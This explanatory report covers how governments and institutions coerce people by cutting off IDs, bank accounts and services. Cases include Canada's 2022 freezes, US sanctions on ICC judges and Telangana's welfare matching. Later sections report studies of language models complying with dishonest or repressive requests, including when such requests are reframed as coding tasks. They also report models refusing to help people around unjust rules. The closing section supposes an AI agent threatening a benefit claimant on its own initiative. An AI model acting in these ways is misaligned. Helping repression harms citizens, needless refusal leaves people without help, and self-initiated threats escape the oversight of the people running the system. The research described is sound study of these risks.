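| Dominican Republic | Nationality and ID | Registry officials, then a court | ID, health care, welfare, education | Impossible, since it depended on ancestry | Partial remedy in a 2014 law |

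## How have bank accounts been used to put pressure on individuals?

A government can cut someone off from money without changing any identity record. Laws against money laundering already require banks to check who their customers are, so the government only has to tell banks whom they may not serve. Canada did this to protesters in February 2022, and the United States has done it since 2025 to judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity.

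### How a bank blocks an account

A block often begins when police or a sanctions authority send the bank a list of names, which the bank compares with its customer records. Because two customers can share a name, a careful bank also checks details such as birth dates before it acts. The customer can still authenticate after a block. In the first section's example, Nadia would enter the right code and see her balance, but the bank would not let her spend it.

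A payment can also lead a bank to block an account. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures* (2022) describes how this works in Canada. Banks assess the risk that customers are laundering money or financing terrorism and monitor their accounts accordingly, a task that machine learning can partly automate. If a customer exceeds the bank's risk threshold, the bank may send a report to FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency, which can pass the information to the police. A "no tipping-off" rule forbids the bank from revealing such a report with the intent to prejudice a criminal investigation. The rule stops suspects from moving their money, but it also means that an innocent customer may not find out what to correct.

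A bank can freeze a person's account, close it, or refuse to open one. A freeze leaves the money in the account but stops the customer from using it. After a closure, the customer normally gets the balance back but has to find another bank. A refusal takes away nothing the person had, but someone whom every bank refuses ends up in much the same position as someone whose account was closed.

A freeze is probably the most useful of the three for coercion. It takes effect immediately, while the person still has rent to pay. Whoever ordered it can also promise to lift it as soon as the person complies, which is harder to do with a closed account.

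### Canada's freezes in February 2022

In late January 2022, truckers and other opponents of COVID-19 vaccine requirements drove to Ottawa and parked in the streets around Parliament. Others blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge, which carries 30 percent of Canada's road trade with the United States. On 14 February, police seized 14 firearms near a blockade at Coutts, Alberta, and charged four people with conspiracy to murder. That day the government declared a public order emergency, using the Emergencies Act of 1988 for the first time.

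An economic order on 15 February required banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to stop serving any "designated person". Nobody had to designate these people first. The term covered anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in an assembly likely to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting trade. It also covered people who travelled to such an assembly or gave money or goods to support it. Institutions had to keep checking whether they held property belonging to such people and report it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or the intelligence service.

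Most of the names came from the RCMP. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, the RCMP shared information about suspects whom the Ontario and Ottawa police had already identified, and about vehicles parked in downtown Ottawa. The RCMP told the Finance Committee that it had passed on personal details from the police database, including people's height and their previous dealings with the police. It said the details also included whether people had witnessed other crimes, which a bank has no obvious need to know.

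Banks also had to look for designated persons themselves, and they didn't know how. A Finance Department official confirmed in testimony published on openparliament.ca that the department had given them no written direction. When the banks asked the RCMP, it told them to "leverage the news" and use public information from the internet and social media. The Canadian Bankers Association said that banks did not use leaked lists of donors, and the Finance Department understood that most freezes resulted from information the RCMP provided. The advice to use public sources may therefore have affected few people.

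The RCMP disclosed information on about 57 people and organisations, and institutions froze about 257 accounts, an average of about 4.5 per name. In the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Evidence* (2022), the Finance Department gave a slightly higher count of about 280 "financial products", including credit cards and lines of credit, worth about 8 million Canadian dollars in total. One payment provider accounted for 3.8 million of this. If that money was in one account, the other products averaged about 15,000 dollars.

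The freezes also affected people who had not protested. If one holder of a joint account was a designated person, the bank could freeze the account for both. The government argued that protesters could otherwise have kept spending through a partner. That is true, but the policy also put pressure on the partner. The Finance Department told banks that they could use their judgement to keep child support payments going, and the Bankers Association later suggested "humanitarian exemptions" for joint account holders. Wealthsimple, an investment company that froze one customer's accounts, said it had to include retirement savings even though these were unlikely to pay for a blockade.

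The order did not require banks to tell customers about a freeze. Some banks told them afterwards and others never did, while credit unions notified many of their customers.

### What released the accounts

In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Finance official said that a person with a frozen account should stop the illegal activity, go home and tell the bank, which could then unfreeze the account fairly quickly. The Bankers Association, in testimony also on openparliament.ca, described a customer whose bank released an account after the customer showed that they had left Ottawa.

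Most people regained access to their accounts when the police changed their assessment. On 21 February the RCMP told financial institutions that it no longer believed the people it had named were taking part. The Bankers Association told the House of Commons that banks acted quickly on this notice. They began unfreezing accounts the same day and, according to the Finance Department, had finished by 24 February, the day after the government ended the emergency. No freeze under the order can therefore have lasted much more than nine days, although a court could keep an account frozen longer under a separate order.

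By the definition used here, these were coercive cutoffs, and the government was fairly open about it. A Finance official said the measures were meant to curtail the funding of illegal activities and to dissuade people from taking part in them. Unlike the bank depositors in Zhengzhou, the protesters were told how to regain access, and those who complied generally did. Whether the coercion was justified depends on how dangerous the blockades were and what else the police could have done.

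In terms of the model in the first section, officials seem to have had little trouble giving protesters enough reason to comply, since most people would rather go home than lose access to their money indefinitely. The number of frozen accounts also understates the pressure, because thousands of people had joined the protests and each had to guess whether their own bank would act. The Finance Department acknowledged that a person who had donated 20 dollars could in theory lose access to an account, though it called this very unlikely.

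It is much less clear how much the freezes helped to end the protests. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry required by the Emergencies Act, called them "highly impactful" and proportionate. The protests lost momentum while the freezes were in force, but between 17 and 21 February the police also arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles. Police had cleared the protesters from the Ambassador Bridge two days before the government issued the order, and access to the Coutts crossing reopened on the day of the order, before a freeze could have had much effect there.

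The Bankers Association and the Finance Department both said they knew of no account that a bank had frozen by mistake. This is weak evidence that no mistakes were made, since customers had no right to notice and the order gave them no way to challenge their status. BNN Bloomberg reported at the time that officials told people with no ties to the protests to contact their bank, which would check their identity. That would help somebody who shared a name with a protester, but it would do little for someone the police had correctly identified and wrongly suspected, because the Bankers Association admitted that banks found it very hard to dispute what the RCMP told them.

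### What the appeal court decided

Civil liberties groups and protesters challenged the measures, and the Federal Court ruled largely in their favour in January 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal on 16 January 2026 but disagreed with the lower court about the freezes. The table lists the appeal court's main findings. The Charter is the part of Canada's constitution that protects individual rights, and section 8 protects against unreasonable search or seizure.

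| What the government did | What the appeal court held | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declared an emergency | Unreasonable and beyond its legal powers | It had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that the Act's conditions were met |
| Banned certain assemblies | Unjustified limit on freedom of expression | The ban also covered peaceful protesters |
| Made banks freeze accounts | Not a search or seizure under section 8 | Section 8 protects privacy, not the use of property |
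| Made banks disclose customers' financial information, and let public bodies share information with banks | Unreasonable search under section 8, and not justified | No warrant, a low standard of suspicion and no review |

The court reasoned that people with frozen accounts briefly lost access to their money, but that the police learned nothing about their finances from the freeze itself. Rouleau had also concluded that freezing was not a seizure, according to Moneyness (2024), a blog about money.

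The court still did not find the freezes lawful. It held that the government had no power to make the emergency declaration under which it issued the economic order. The ruling on section 8 matters more for the future, because if a government declared an emergency properly, section 8 would not stop it from ordering banks to freeze accounts without a warrant.

The Canadian Bill of Rights, an older federal statute, might protect people whose accounts are frozen, because it says that people may not lose their property without due process. Kristen Nagle, a nurse who had joined the protests, and her organisation made this argument, but their accounts had not been frozen and the court found that they had no standing to sue. Two other protesters, Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, did have their accounts frozen but did not make the argument, so the court declined to decide it. For anyone concerned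 about coercion, this is probably the biggest gap in the ruling, because losing access to their money pushed people to go home far more than the police learning about their finances did.

The court strongly criticised the order's disclosure requirement, finding that it had "effectively deputized" banks as agents of the RCMP. Banks had to hand over customers' financial information whenever they had "reason to believe" that someone was a designated person, and the police were apparently free to use it as evidence in a prosecution. The court found it "troubling in the extreme" that banks might rely on news or social media to identify people. It suggested alternatives such as requiring prior authorisation, creating a way to appeal, or barring the police from using the information in prosecutions without a court's approval.

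In the *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument*, filed with the Supreme Court in March 2026, the Attorney General of Canada argued that both courts had judged an urgent decision with hindsight. The Attorney General also argued that the courts should not have applied the demanding standards of criminal investigations, because the information was shared to make the freezes work, and the freezes were meant to get protesters to leave without the police having to use force.

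The government has a point, since a bank cannot freeze a suspect's account unless it knows who the suspect is. But this justifies sending names to banks better than it justifies making banks send transaction details back to the police. Some of the court's alternatives, such as a ban on using the information in prosecutions, would not have slowed the freezes because they would have taken effect only after the freezes.

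On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It will also hear cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The parties and others have until May 2027 to file their arguments, and the court has not set a hearing date. The appeal ruling stands for now, but the Supreme Court could change any part of it that the parties dispute. In the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), the group's director promised to defend the ruling but accepted that governments need such powers in extreme circumstances.

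### US sanctions on judges in The Hague

Canada put pressure on people within its own borders through banks it regulated. The United States has been able to put similar pressure on judges who live in Europe and work for an international court.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorised sanctions against people involved in certain ICC cases. In August the government sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, after the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged war crimes in Gaza. Agence Europe reports that, according to Guillou, the sanctions bar him from entering the United States, freeze any assets he has there, and prohibit American people and companies from providing services to him or receiving services from him. He called the ban on services the heart of the sanctions.

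Trump and the ICC disagree about whether the court had the right to act. In his order, Trump maintains that the court has no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel, since neither has joined it, and that its actions against them are baseless. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of its members, whatever the suspect's nationality, and it counts Palestine as a member.

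Guillou's bank cancelled his Visa card because Visa is American, according to *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal immediately closed his accounts and Expedia cancelled his bookings, he told Le Monde in an interview summarised in heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, lost her Amazon and Google accounts and her credit cards, "no matter where they were issued". She said she did not know whether a bank transfer would go through and constantly worried that her other accounts would vanish, according to a news article reproduced in Link mailing list's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*.

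American law forbade some of these companies to serve the judges. But the sanctions also affected the judges' dealings with companies that the law did not directly bind. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, gives the example of a bank in the European Union that closes a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its business in the United States. The bank gives up one customer to avoid risking its access to a very large market. Lawyers call this overcompliance.

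Card networks are a chokepoint, in Farrell and Newman's terms, and the United States has jurisdiction over them. International card systems handled two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2024, according to European Central Bank figures cited by Agence Europe. A French judge with a valid French ID and money in a French bank account can still be unable to pay by card in a French shop if the card belongs to an American network.

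The sanctions also differ from the Canadian freezes in that Guillou could not end them by going home and calling his bank. The decision that led to his listing had already been made, so for him the sanctions are largely a punishment. They put more pressure on future decisions by him and other judges, because everyone at the court now knows what can happen to a judge who rules against an American ally. The prospect of further sanctions is a threat in Nozick's sense, since the order announced it publicly and the later listings made it credible. It would count as successful coercion only if a judge ruled differently because of it, which would be very hard to prove because a judge who gave in would have a strong reason to cite legal grounds instead.

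Whether the threat is wrongful depends partly on the dispute over jurisdiction, but even someone who thinks the court exceeded its powers could object to the method. Losing parties normally challenge a ruling through argument or appeal, and a judge who has to weigh the risk of losing a bank card is less independent. Russia has also targeted these officials. A Russian court tried the ICC prosecutor and eight judges in absentia, including Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza of Peru, who is also under US sanctions.

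Guillou has asked the European Union to block the effect of the sanctions in Europe and to build its own payment systems, including a digital euro. He told Euronews (2026) that he could manage because he remembered life in the 1990s, but that for a 25-year-old whose whole life is online, the same sanctions would be "a true civil death". A digital euro would remove the dependence on American card companies, but it would also give European authorities a larger role in payments. Whether it protected people in general or only those under US sanctions would depend on who could order a freeze within the new system.

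### Why banks cut off more people than they must

Banks often act on their own judgement, as the European bank in the Verfassungsblog example does. The law can require them to look for crime and penalise them for missing it. If there is no similar penalty for dropping an innocent customer, a bank has good reason to close too many accounts.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a customer earns a bank 100 a year in profit, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the customer is laundering money and will cost the bank a fine of 200,000. The expected fine is 0.001 × 200,000 = 200, so the bank does better by closing the account, even though 999 out of 1,000 such customers are innocent. Now suppose the bank must pay 150 to every innocent customer it drops. Closing the account then costs it 100 in lost profit and about 150 in expected compensation. The total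 of about 250 is more than the expected fine, so the bank keeps the customer.

Canada's emergency order also gave banks a reason to err towards freezing accounts. Ignoring the order was an offence, but nobody could sue a bank for complying in good faith. The Finance Department pointed out that the government remained liable for damage from wrongful freezes. A customer might eventually be compensated, but the government's liability gave the bank no reason to be careful when it froze the account.

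Banks can also avoid an entire group. Ether Capital, a Canadian cryptocurrency business, told the Finance Committee it feared that bad publicity from the protests would lead banks and auditors to stop serving the whole sector. A business that had never handled a protester's money would then find it hard to get an account, even though no official had made a decision about it. This would not be a coercive cutoff, because nobody would be trying to change the business's behaviour. But it would give more leverage to anyone who could threaten the accounts of its customers or staff, since people with few other banks to turn to have more to lose.

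Fining banks heavily for both kinds of error would not be enough, because they might respond by refusing applicants who look risky. A bank that never opens an account can't have to pay compensation for closing it. Laws that entitle people to a basic account are meant to address such refusals.

### When a fast freeze protects people

There is a good argument for letting banks freeze accounts quickly and without warning. The Finance Department told the committee that, in normal times, Canadian banks may freeze an account to protect the customer when they suspect fraud or theft. Suppose a fraudster tricks a pensioner into transferring her savings and can move the money on within an hour. If the bank had to wait until the next morning for a judge to approve a freeze, the receiving account would already be empty. Warning the account holder first would be just as useless, because the account holder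 may be the thief.

This argument justifies freezing an account quickly, but not taking a long time to release it. Once the money is safe, the bank can take evidence from both sides, and a reviewer can release an innocent person's account within days. The bank may also be able to hold only the disputed sum. If a stolen 200 reaches a shopkeeper who has 10,000 in her account, freezing only the 200 protects the victim just as much as freezing the whole account would, and the shopkeeper can still pay her staff.

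A customer who hears only that her account is "under review" can't tell whether the bank has noticed a fraud, confused her with someone else or acted on a request from an official she has annoyed. Dishonest ration dealers in Jharkhand blamed the fingerprint scanner, and a dishonest official could similarly blame a fraud check. Banks could keep the initial silence short, then identify the requester to the customer unless a judge extended the secrecy. This would tell a fraudster little that the freeze hadn't already revealed, but would make it harder for an official to disguise a threat.

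## What does AI add for people who control these systems?

None of the cutoffs described so far depended on AI. The Social Security Administration used a list and a batch update to record thousands of living people as dead, and Zhengzhou's officials only had to turn some codes red. AI probably matters more for the other work that coercion requires. Punishing 10,000 people takes little more than their names, but making them do something also involves telling them what it is, finding out who has done it, and restoring access only for those people.

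Suppose the official who wanted Nadia to withdraw her complaint now wants to silence everyone who has complained about the local police. He has to link the complaints to the national ID register, choose whom to threaten, tell each person what to do, cut off those who refuse, check whether people comply, and handle appeals.

Governments and companies use "AI" to mean quite different kinds of software that might help someone who controls an identity system. Record-matching software compares names, numbers and addresses using rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples, such as pairs of photographs that show the same person. Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning programs that read and write text and can operate other software.

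| Step | What older software could already do | What current AI makes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Link records | Join databases that share an ID number; match similar names | Matching faces and free text when there is no shared number |
| Choose targets | Filter people by fixed criteria | Reading complaints, messages and posts to guess what someone thinks or plans |
| Set a demand | Send everyone the same letter | Writing to each person about their own case, and bargaining |
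| Apply the cutoff | Change thousands of records overnight | Very little |
| Watch for compliance | Flag a payment, a login or a border crossing | Recognising people on camera; judging from text whether someone obeyed |
| Handle appeals | Queue cases and send standard replies | Reading and answering every appeal |

The right-hand column is partly inference. Deployed systems already link records, pick people out and monitor them, but there is no well-documented case of a government using a language model to threaten people with cutoffs or to reject their appeals.

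### How Telangana matched a rickshaw puller to a car

Plain record matching can do a lot of damage by itself. According to Amnesty International (2024), the Indian state of Telangana's Samagra Vedika system collects data about each person from several sources, including car ownership records, to assess whether they qualify for welfare. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, says governments call the resulting profile a "golden record".

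Bismillah Bee, a poor widow, should have received subsidised food every month. Samagra Vedika wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and officials trusted the match and refused her. When they accepted that it was wrong, they gave another reason to refuse her. She had been waiting for more than seven years when one of the journalists visited her.

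Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to the investigation, which the Pulitzer Center carried. The journalists put the number of people wrongly denied food at over 15,000, which is probably a minimum because it can include only mistakes that came to light. In the northern state of Haryana, The Reporters' Collective found that thousands of people lost their pensions after a similar database wrongly listed them as dead.

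Jayesh Ranjan, a senior Telangana official, defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. He said the "AI algorithm" filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before. He also said that officials personally check cases where it misses a genuine beneficiary, and that the press had highlighted only one such case.

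Even if the 95 percent figure is right, it measures how many ineligible people the system catches, not how many eligible people it rejects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million households hold food cards and 3 percent of them own a car. The software catches 95 percent of the car owners, or 285,000 households. It also wrongly links 1 percent of the other households, or 97,000, to somebody else's car. About a quarter of the households it flags have no car.

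In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify the more than 1.9 million cancelled cards in person. The News Minute reports that the judges also wanted to know how the state had applied its 17 criteria.

Ranjan called the system AI, but matching names across databases does not require machine learning, and a clerk comparing two lists could have confused the same two men. The software could repeat such mistakes across a whole state, and officials were slow to overrule it. The wrongful denials were exclusion errors, since there is no sign that anyone meant to harm Bee or wanted something from her. But an official who did want to threaten people in Telangana would not need to link their records first, because that has already been done.

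### Searching for faces among phone subscribers

India's telecommunications department built a machine-learning system called ASTR to find fraudulent phone lines. Its neural network compares the photographs that phone companies take of their subscribers and groups faces that are at least 97.5 percent similar. ASTR then compares the subscribers' names, allowing for differences in spelling. If the same face appears under several names, the phone company has to verify the lines again and disconnect any that fail. In May 2023 the department said it had analysed about 870 million lines, found more than 4 million suspicious ones and disconnected more than 3.6 million.

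No clerk could compare hundreds of millions of photographs with each other, so AI made a new kind of search possible. The department uses it to disconnect fraudsters' phones, which is not coercion, but the same search could find every line a particular journalist had registered. Losing a phone line can also shut a person out of other services, since many send one-time passwords to it, as Jharkhand's ration shops did.

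### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) looks for the features that let AI systems serve authoritarian purposes. It follows six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use, using audits, investigative reports, procurement notices and leaked screenshots.

| System | Where | What it does | What the comparison reports |
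|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines police surveillance data | Simple rules decided whom police detained |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Recognises faces, including for paying fares | By 2022, police had detained 141 people it identified, over protests |
| Lavender | Israeli army, in Gaza | Recommends military targets | Investigators say analysts spent 20 seconds on a target; the army says analysts verify them |
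| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flags welfare applications for possible fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city scrapped it |
| Facial recognition vans | UK | Look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion and procedures vary |
| Flock Safety cameras | US | Record vehicle number plates | Users log vague reasons for searches, and the company cannot detect abuse |

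In several of these countries, authorities used ordinary administrative data to control people. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but the system also draws on passport and public-service databases. Many people who had attended protests reported that police arrested them preemptively before major holidays. The most centralized systems, Sfera and the Xinjiang platform, also leave few institutions able to object. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

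The Xinjiang platform is a reason for caution about claims of what AI adds. It gathers medical, location and communications data and uses computer vision to read faces, but fairly crude rules determine who is detained. Much of the danger came from the amount of data and from what the police were willing to do with it.

Human approval was a weak safeguard in the Lavender case, if the investigators are right. At 20 seconds a case, one person could have approved all 6,231 names on the first Social Security list in about 35 hours, and an agency could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every name.

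Sania and colleagues also warn about fragmented systems. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities, and the police, the company, businesses and homeowners' associations share responsibility for them, which makes it hard to say who should answer for misuse. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get around state limits on the data. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a fragmented network can have a strong panopticon effect and no chokepoint. An official who can revoke Nadia's ID might learn from the cameras where she goes, even though Flock itself could not revoke it.

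Sania and colleagues picked systems that used AI for surveillance, policing or information control and had enough public documentation in English. They looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. Their cases therefore cannot show how often centralized data leads to repression. They also can't separate the effect of a political regime from the effect of a system's purpose, because the Dutch case is a welfare check and the Israeli one selects people to attack. The comparison does establish that the same weaknesses can appear in both democracies and autocracies.

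### Watching everyone instead of a few

Some demands are easy to check. If the official tells Nadia to withdraw her complaint, he can see in the police database whether she has. But no database records whether she has stopped talking to journalists, so somebody has to follow her or read her messages to find out. By reducing the work this takes, AI could increase the number of things a controller can realistically demand.

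The first section's model illustrates how much this could matter. Nadia would lose 50 a day for 60 days if she were cut off. Suppose talking to journalists is worth 500 to her. The threat then works if D, the extra chance of a cutoff if she refuses, is above 500 / (50 × 60), or about 0.17. Suppose also that the official has threatened 10,000 people but his staff can check only 200 of them, picked at random. A person who refuses has a 2 percent chance of a cutoff, so D is 0.02 and nearly everyone can ignore the threat. If software instead checks all 10,000, catches 80 percent of those who refuse and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who comply, D is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The threat now works on Nadia, even though the software makes far more mistakes than the staff did.

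Banks already use machine learning to watch customers. Older monitoring software applies fixed rules, such as flagging any cash deposit above $10,000. Newer systems learn from past investigations which combinations of payments tend to be suspicious. When Google launched one such system in 2023, it reported that HSBC had used it to find two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity while cutting alerts by more than 60 percent.

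Fewer alerts should mean fewer pointless investigations of ordinary customers. But the software can learn to find whatever its trainers label. With enough examples of people who had travelled to protests, it could probably use fuel purchases, hotel bookings and donations to pick out others who had made the trip. In 2022 Canada's banks mostly relied on names from the police. A government with such a model could give banks a much longer but less reliable list.

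A language model could also make the threat more convincing. If Nadia received a letter that mentioned her meeting with a journalist last Tuesday, she would think someone was watching her and raise her own estimate of D, even if nobody had the staff to keep watching. The model could write to people in their own language, answer their questions and offer different terms to different people. This is speculative, but it requires only the ordinary ability to write letters.

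AI could help either side in an appeal. Bee had to prove to several offices that she did not own a car. A program that compared the two men's birth dates and addresses might have settled the matter in minutes, and threats are weaker when errors can be corrected quickly. The same program could instead send each applicant a polite, detailed refusal, and another each time they submitted a new document. Nadia would not be able to tell whether a person had ever read her appeal.

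### Does coercion need many willing people?

A bigger worry is that AI might replace the people who would have said no. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Once AI can do their work, a leader may need hardly anyone. Davidson and colleagues have in mind future AI that outperforms people at most things, and a leader who wants to seize a state. Applied to identity systems, the argument would run like this:

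- coercing people on a large scale takes the cooperation of many others;
- some of them refuse, stall or tell the public, which limits what a controller can do;
- AI can do their work;
- AI will carry out orders that they would have refused.

It takes very few people to cut others off. At Social Security, a group of analysts and one person with access to the database were enough for the first list. The earlier project for people over 115 had a working group of about 15, with some 10 others joining regularly, according to the disclosure attached to Blumenthal and Warren's (2026) letter to Jon Koval. Far more people enforce a cutoff, including bank clerks, employers and landlords, but ordinary software replaced their judgement years ago.

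Other steps still take a lot of labour, including reading messages, following people, answering appeals and making arrests. AI can already do some of the reading and answering, but it cannot detain anyone at a field office.

People sometimes refuse, but their refusals do not always achieve much. The first refusal at Social Security stopped nothing, though the second, backed by a check of 25 names, seems at least to have delayed a much larger plan. The government also did not need AI to replace people. Michelle King, an acting commissioner, reportedly lost her post after refusing to give the DOGE team access to sensitive databases. Between February and June 2025, three DOGE associates became chief information officer in turn.

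Replacing people with other people, however, takes time and attracts news coverage, and those who leave can talk, as Jeremiah Schofield did. An official who used software from the start would have no departing staff who could do so. The lack of witnesses seems a stronger reason for concern than any saving in wages.

Much of the staff's work was simple enough to automate. A short program could have done the analysts' matching. Checking 25 records for signs of citizenship is harder, but a language model with access to the files could probably do it. The staff's most important contribution was to take a sample that nobody had asked for and then tell a superior that the list was wrong. An AI system might do this too, if its makers had trained it to and its operator had not told it to stop.

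### Simple updates, bad data and logs

Controllers have little use for AI in a cutoff meant to drive people out of the country, because a batch update is enough. Homeland Security did not need to know what each immigrant was thinking. AI could be more useful when coercion depends on what people do afterwards, because the controller then needs to know who has obeyed. Russia's call-up register did not always record this correctly.

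Bad data weakens threats, but it has to be very bad before people can ignore them. If the software in the example of the 10,000 wrongly flags half of those who comply, D falls from 0.70 to 0.30, still well above the 0.17 needed for the threat to work on Nadia. She could ignore the threat only if the software wrongly flagged about 63 percent of those who comply. A government that only wants people to be afraid may not care about accuracy.

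Automation also leaves logs. A database can record who changed an entry and when, and a company that runs a language model may keep the instructions it received. These records could be better evidence than someone's memory of a phone call. But a log is useful only if an independent person can read it and its entries are informative. Flock requires police to give a reason for each search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague to audit.

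With AI, a controller may also never have to write down an incriminating instruction. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported it themselves, 95 percent were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75 percent were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 12 to 16 percent were. An official could similarly ask software to "reduce complaints about the police" without specifying how, and the log would contain a goal that sounds respectable.

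### Would the software refuse?

In the same research, other participants wrote instructions for either a human or a language model. Humans followed fully dishonest instructions 42 percent of the time in the die-roll game and 26 percent in a game about tax evasion. GPT-4 followed them 93 percent of the time in the die-roll game and 61 percent in the tax game. The models are old and the stakes were low, but the experiment is unusual in comparing AI directly with the people it might replace. The safeguard that worked best was an explicit instruction from the user not to cheat, which a dishonest official would be unlikely to give.

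Newer models often refuse when someone openly asks for help with repression. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* describes a March 2026 test of five leading models on 138 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. DeepSeek, for instance, designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that penalised people for joining unauthorised protests.

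Hall then presented the requests as routine programming tasks in software with an obviously authoritarian purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose, but Claude once declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents. Hall used language models to score the answers and had not yet done a planned check of a sample against human judgement, but scoring errors could not easily explain a gap this large.

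Identity systems are a particularly hard case because an abusive order can look exactly like a legitimate one. Social Security has to record real deaths every day, so a model that refused to enter death dates would be useless there. To avoid recording the immigrants as dead, it would have had to request their death certificates.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests that involved gaining power or taking it from others. On average, the models refused 23.6 percent of requests in which the user would gain power at someone else's expense. They refused 41.3 percent of these when a whole society would lose power, but 13.8 percent when a single person would. That is discouraging for people whom an official might target, since the official can threaten 10,000 people with 10,000 separate requests.

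The refusal rates do not measure how often models would reject an unlawful order. The requests named no method, and some concerned ordinary ambitions, such as a promotion at a rival's expense, that a model has little reason to refuse. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. More reassuringly, the models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, especially when the stated aim was to take power from an individual. This might slow a campaign in which one AI program assigns tasks to others.

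Average refusal of power-related requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent across the models. A controller can choose which model to use, and might pick one whose refusals suit him. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the people would peacefully support the government. Liu and colleagues cannot say whether regulation, training data or something else caused this pattern, but it shows that refusals can protect a government from its citizens as well as citizens from their government.

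Some developers want their models to refuse requests that would be used against citizens. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude's behaviour. It tells Claude to refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The reasoning, which is close to that of Davidson and colleagues, is that illegitimate power has usually depended on many people's cooperation, and that Claude should be able to withhold its own.

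Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that some specialised models do not fully fit it and that the company told *Time* magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but it relied on its contract, not the constitution. Abiri argues that such decisions should rest with public institutions rather than depend on a company's resolve. Hall similarly argues against relying on refusals at all, on the grounds that private companies should not decide which requests an elected government may make. Both points are fair, but neither helps much when the government itself is breaking the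 law.

Models can also refuse to help someone who has lost access. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve to be obeyed, but they usually declined anyway. If Nadia asked such a model how to collect her wages while her ID was wrongly revoked, it might well agree that the revocation was unfair and then tell her to contact the issuer.

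## Could an AI system coerce people through identity systems on its own?

No AI system is known to have coerced someone through an identity system on its own initiative. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating other software, have broken into real companies during tests and deleted records there. One agent publicly attacked a man who had rejected its work. But none of these agents is known to have controlled anyone's identity record, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of incidents and from simulations.

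Here, an AI system coerces someone "on its own initiative" if it chooses to use a threat, even if a person started the system and chose its goal. Suppose the welfare office tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of appeals. The agent suspends Nadia's child benefit and writes to her that payments will resume when she withdraws her appeal. Nobody asked for a threat, and the agent needed no goal beyond its assigned task to make one. If an official had asked for the threat, the official would be the one coercing Nadia, using the AI as a tool.

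### What the agent would need

The agent would need a goal that coercion serves, a way to change the record or get it changed, a way to tell Nadia what to do, and enough time before humans restore her access.

Any agent that can send email can easily tell Nadia what she must do, but the demand also gives her evidence. She may blame a computer error if her benefit stops without explanation, but if a letter says she must withdraw her appeal, she can show it to a lawyer or a newspaper. An official's superiors may support such a threat, whereas staff who discover that software made one have little reason to defend it. The agent's threat would probably work best if the letter looked like an ordinary decision and Nadia's complaint about it went back to the same agent.

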